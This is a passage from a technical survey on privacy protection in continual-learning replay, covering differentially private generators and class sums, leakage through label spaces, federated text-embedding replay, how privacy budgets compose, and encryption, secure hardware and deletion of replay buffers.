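Differential privacy in replay goes back to *Differentially Private Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2019). The method was meant for institutions such as hospitals that may have to delete old patient data but still want their models to remember what they learned from it. The system trains an image generator for each class, deletes the data and replays generated images. It limits the size of each gradient and adds noise while training the generator, so the finished generator is differentially private.

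They tested the system on handwritten digits, introducing two digits at a time. It worked reasonably well with $\varepsilon$ of 1 or 2 for each generator when they treated 1% of the data as public and used it to help train the generators. Without public data, it did much worse than a non-private version, even at $\varepsilon=5$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, which the paper calls excessively generous. Handwritten digits are among the easiest images to generate, so this was an early sign that private generators need a lot of data or a good starting point.

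Several later methods trained their models privately but kept unprotected buffers, according to Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*. Their own methods keep no private information between tasks unless differential privacy protects it. One of them uses a frozen, publicly trained encoder and stores a single noisy sum for each class $c$:

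$$s_c\leftarrow s_c+\sum_{x\in D_{t,c}}\frac{e(x)}{\lVert e(x)\rVert}+\text{noise},$$

where $D_{t,c}$ contains the examples of class $c$ in task $t$. Dividing each vector by its length ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most 1. To classify a new image, the system chooses the class whose sum points in the most similar direction. It needs only the direction, so it never has to release the number of examples in a class.

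This resembles replay from class averages, which leak private information when few people contribute, but it adds enough noise to protect even the smallest classes. Because the noise does not shrink for a small class, it may hide the class's direction completely, which reduces accuracy but not privacy.

Tobaben and colleagues also tested a method that trains small additional parts of the network for each task, limiting the gradients and adding noise to them. On CIFAR-100 and a harder collection of 200 classes, both methods were more accurate at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=8$ than an improved version of an earlier method with an unprotected buffer. Good accuracy under differential privacy therefore doesn't always require keeping individual records, at least with a strong pretrained encoder.

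### A label can reveal a patient

A classifier can break the guarantee through its list of possible answers, even if its weights are private. Suppose a hospital's data contain only the labels "healthy" and "type 1", and one patient with "type 2" arrives. If the new classifier can answer "type 2", anyone who knew that patient's diagnosis can tell with certainty that the hospital used the patient's data. Tobaben and colleagues prove that no amount of noise in the weights can fix this.

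They offer two solutions. The hospital can use a public list of diagnoses that does not depend on its patients, and either assign any diagnosis not on the list to a broader category or drop it. Or it can publish a label only if the number of examples plus random noise exceeds a threshold. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-7}$, such a procedure drops a class with fewer than 13 examples at least 99% of the time. The team also derives a minimum dropping probability that applies to every private procedure, so a different threshold rule cannot avoid dropping small classes.

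This is a serious limitation for medicine, where rare conditions may be both the most important to remember and the most identifying. In latent replay, protecting only the activations would also leave the stored labels readable.

### Private replay for text and small datasets

A method from June 2026 releases private summaries of text embeddings for replay. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Sharma (2026), in *Canonicalized Stable-List Replay for Private Federated Continual Learning over Language-Model Embeddings*, designed it for clients that train a shared model without exchanging their texts:

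1. Each client encodes its texts with a frozen language model and privately produces a short list of Gaussian distributions that might describe the embeddings.
2. Each client evaluates its distributions at the embeddings of the same public sentences, and the server groups distributions that give similar values.
3. The server averages the means, covariances and labels within each group, and adds noise.
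4. The clients replay artificial embeddings drawn from the resulting mixture.

Without the public sentences, averaging the first item on each client's list could mix up unrelated topics, because two clients may list similar distributions in different orders.

The method protects everything a client contributes across all rounds, not just one text. At $\varepsilon=4$, it scored 3.9 to 5.6 points higher than the best competing private method on four benchmarks. On news classification, for example, its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 57.4% for the competing method and 63.5% for a non-private one.

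The stated privacy budget covers only the replay summaries. Clients also send classifier updates during training, which can reveal the embeddings that produced them. If clients send these updates without noise, the complete system has no differential privacy guarantee, however small the replay budget is. Shihab and colleagues say this and recommend combining the method with private training, but that would use more of the budget or reduce accuracy.

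*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* stores a covariance matrix and generates replay features from its main directions. In a July 2026 simulation with 600 samples, $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noisy matrix preserved those directions almost perfectly (a fidelity of 0.99), and a membership attack did no better than guessing. With few samples, the paper found no setting that gave both a useful matrix and a guarantee.

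This is again because one sample can change the result by an amount proportional to $2/n$. With 15 samples, about the number behind an average prototype in Salami and colleagues' ImageNet-A test, the system would need 40 times as much noise as with 600. The successful result is encouraging, but it comes from simulated data. The failed attack is stronger evidence of privacy than the budget of 8.

If 600 samples come from six patients, protecting one sample does not protect a patient who contributed 100. For someone with $k$ samples, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ can grow to $k$ times the stated value. A medical system should therefore define neighbouring datasets by patient, much as Shihab and colleagues define them by client.

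### How budgets add up over tasks

The total privacy budget depends on whether the same person's data appear in more than one task. If each person appears in only one task and every task uses $\varepsilon=1$, the guarantee for each person is still $\varepsilon=1$ after 100 tasks. Tobaben and colleagues assume one task per person in their experiments. That is reasonable for a stream of new patients but not for a phone that keeps learning from its owner.

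If the same person appears in every task, the costs add up. Ten releases with $\varepsilon=1$ have a total of at most 10. A more careful calculation gives a lower total for Gaussian noise. Let $\sigma_t$ be the noise in release $t$, divided by the largest change one person can cause. Shihab and colleagues use the rule

$$\varepsilon=\min_{\alpha>1}\left\{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma_t^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}\right\},$$

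with one such term for each noisy quantity released. If every $\sigma_t$ equals $\sigma$, the minimum is

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)},\qquad \rho=\frac{T}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma=10$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the total privacy loss $\varepsilon$ is 0.48 for one release, 1.57 for ten and 5.3 for 100. Adding the individual losses would give 4.8 for ten releases and 48 for 100. To keep the total constant, the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of releases. A system meant to run for years therefore needs a limit, set in advance, on how many times it uses each person's data, or it must stop when the privacy budget runs out.

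Running totals can be published with less noise for the same privacy guarantee. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) uses the binary mechanism to publish an updated matrix of second moments, which is used to compute a covariance matrix, after every example. The mechanism adds noise to subtotals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on examples. After seven examples, it gets the total by adding the noisy subtotals for a block of four, a block of two and a single example.

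Each example affects only a few blocks, so the noise grows with $\log_2(4n)$ for a stream of $n$ examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million raises this factor only from about 12 to 22. The guarantee covers all the published versions together, so, unlike with ordinary averages, subtracting one version from the next does not expose the newest record.

### Encryption, secure hardware and deletion

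Encryption at rest means storing the buffer in encrypted form. If the cipher is sound, someone who copies the storage without the key learns little beyond the buffer's size and has no activations to invert. Unlike noise, encryption does not reduce accuracy, because the system recovers the exact activations when it needs them.

Encrypting the buffer is a good defence against someone who steals a switched-off device, buys used hardware or finds a backup. It fails if the key is stored with the buffer and nothing else protects the key. It also doesn't stop an insider or malware with permission to use the key.

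Secure hardware can protect the activations while the system uses them. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory that the operating system cannot read. They can also prove to a remote user which program is running there, so a hospital could release its key only to an approved training program. This can keep the activations from a cloud provider's staff or malware elsewhere on the machine. But the guarantee depends on the processor's design, and attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from these areas by measuring memory access or timing.

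Deleting records after a fixed period limits how much a single theft can expose. If a system deletes each record after 30 days, a thief who copies the buffer once gets at most 30 days of records. If it instead replaces records at random, some could remain for years. Tobaben and colleagues note that data-protection rules such as the GDPR also restrict how long organisations may keep personal data.

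Deletion conflicts with the purpose of replay, since the oldest records are often the ones that prevent forgetting. A system could keep a differentially private summary after deleting the records, as Farquhar and Gal proposed with their generators. Deletion also has to cover backups. If every copy of the records is encrypted with the same key, destroying all copies of that key makes the records unreadable everywhere at once. None of these measures removes what the model's weights have learned from the data.

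These measures do not help if an attacker controls the training process. That process has to read the activations, so it has access to the key, runs inside the secure area and handles every record before its deletion date. The attacker can copy the records, stop the deletions and see new images before the encoder processes them, so those images need no inversion. Noise added before the attack still limits what the stored records reveal, because the system no longer has the exact activations.
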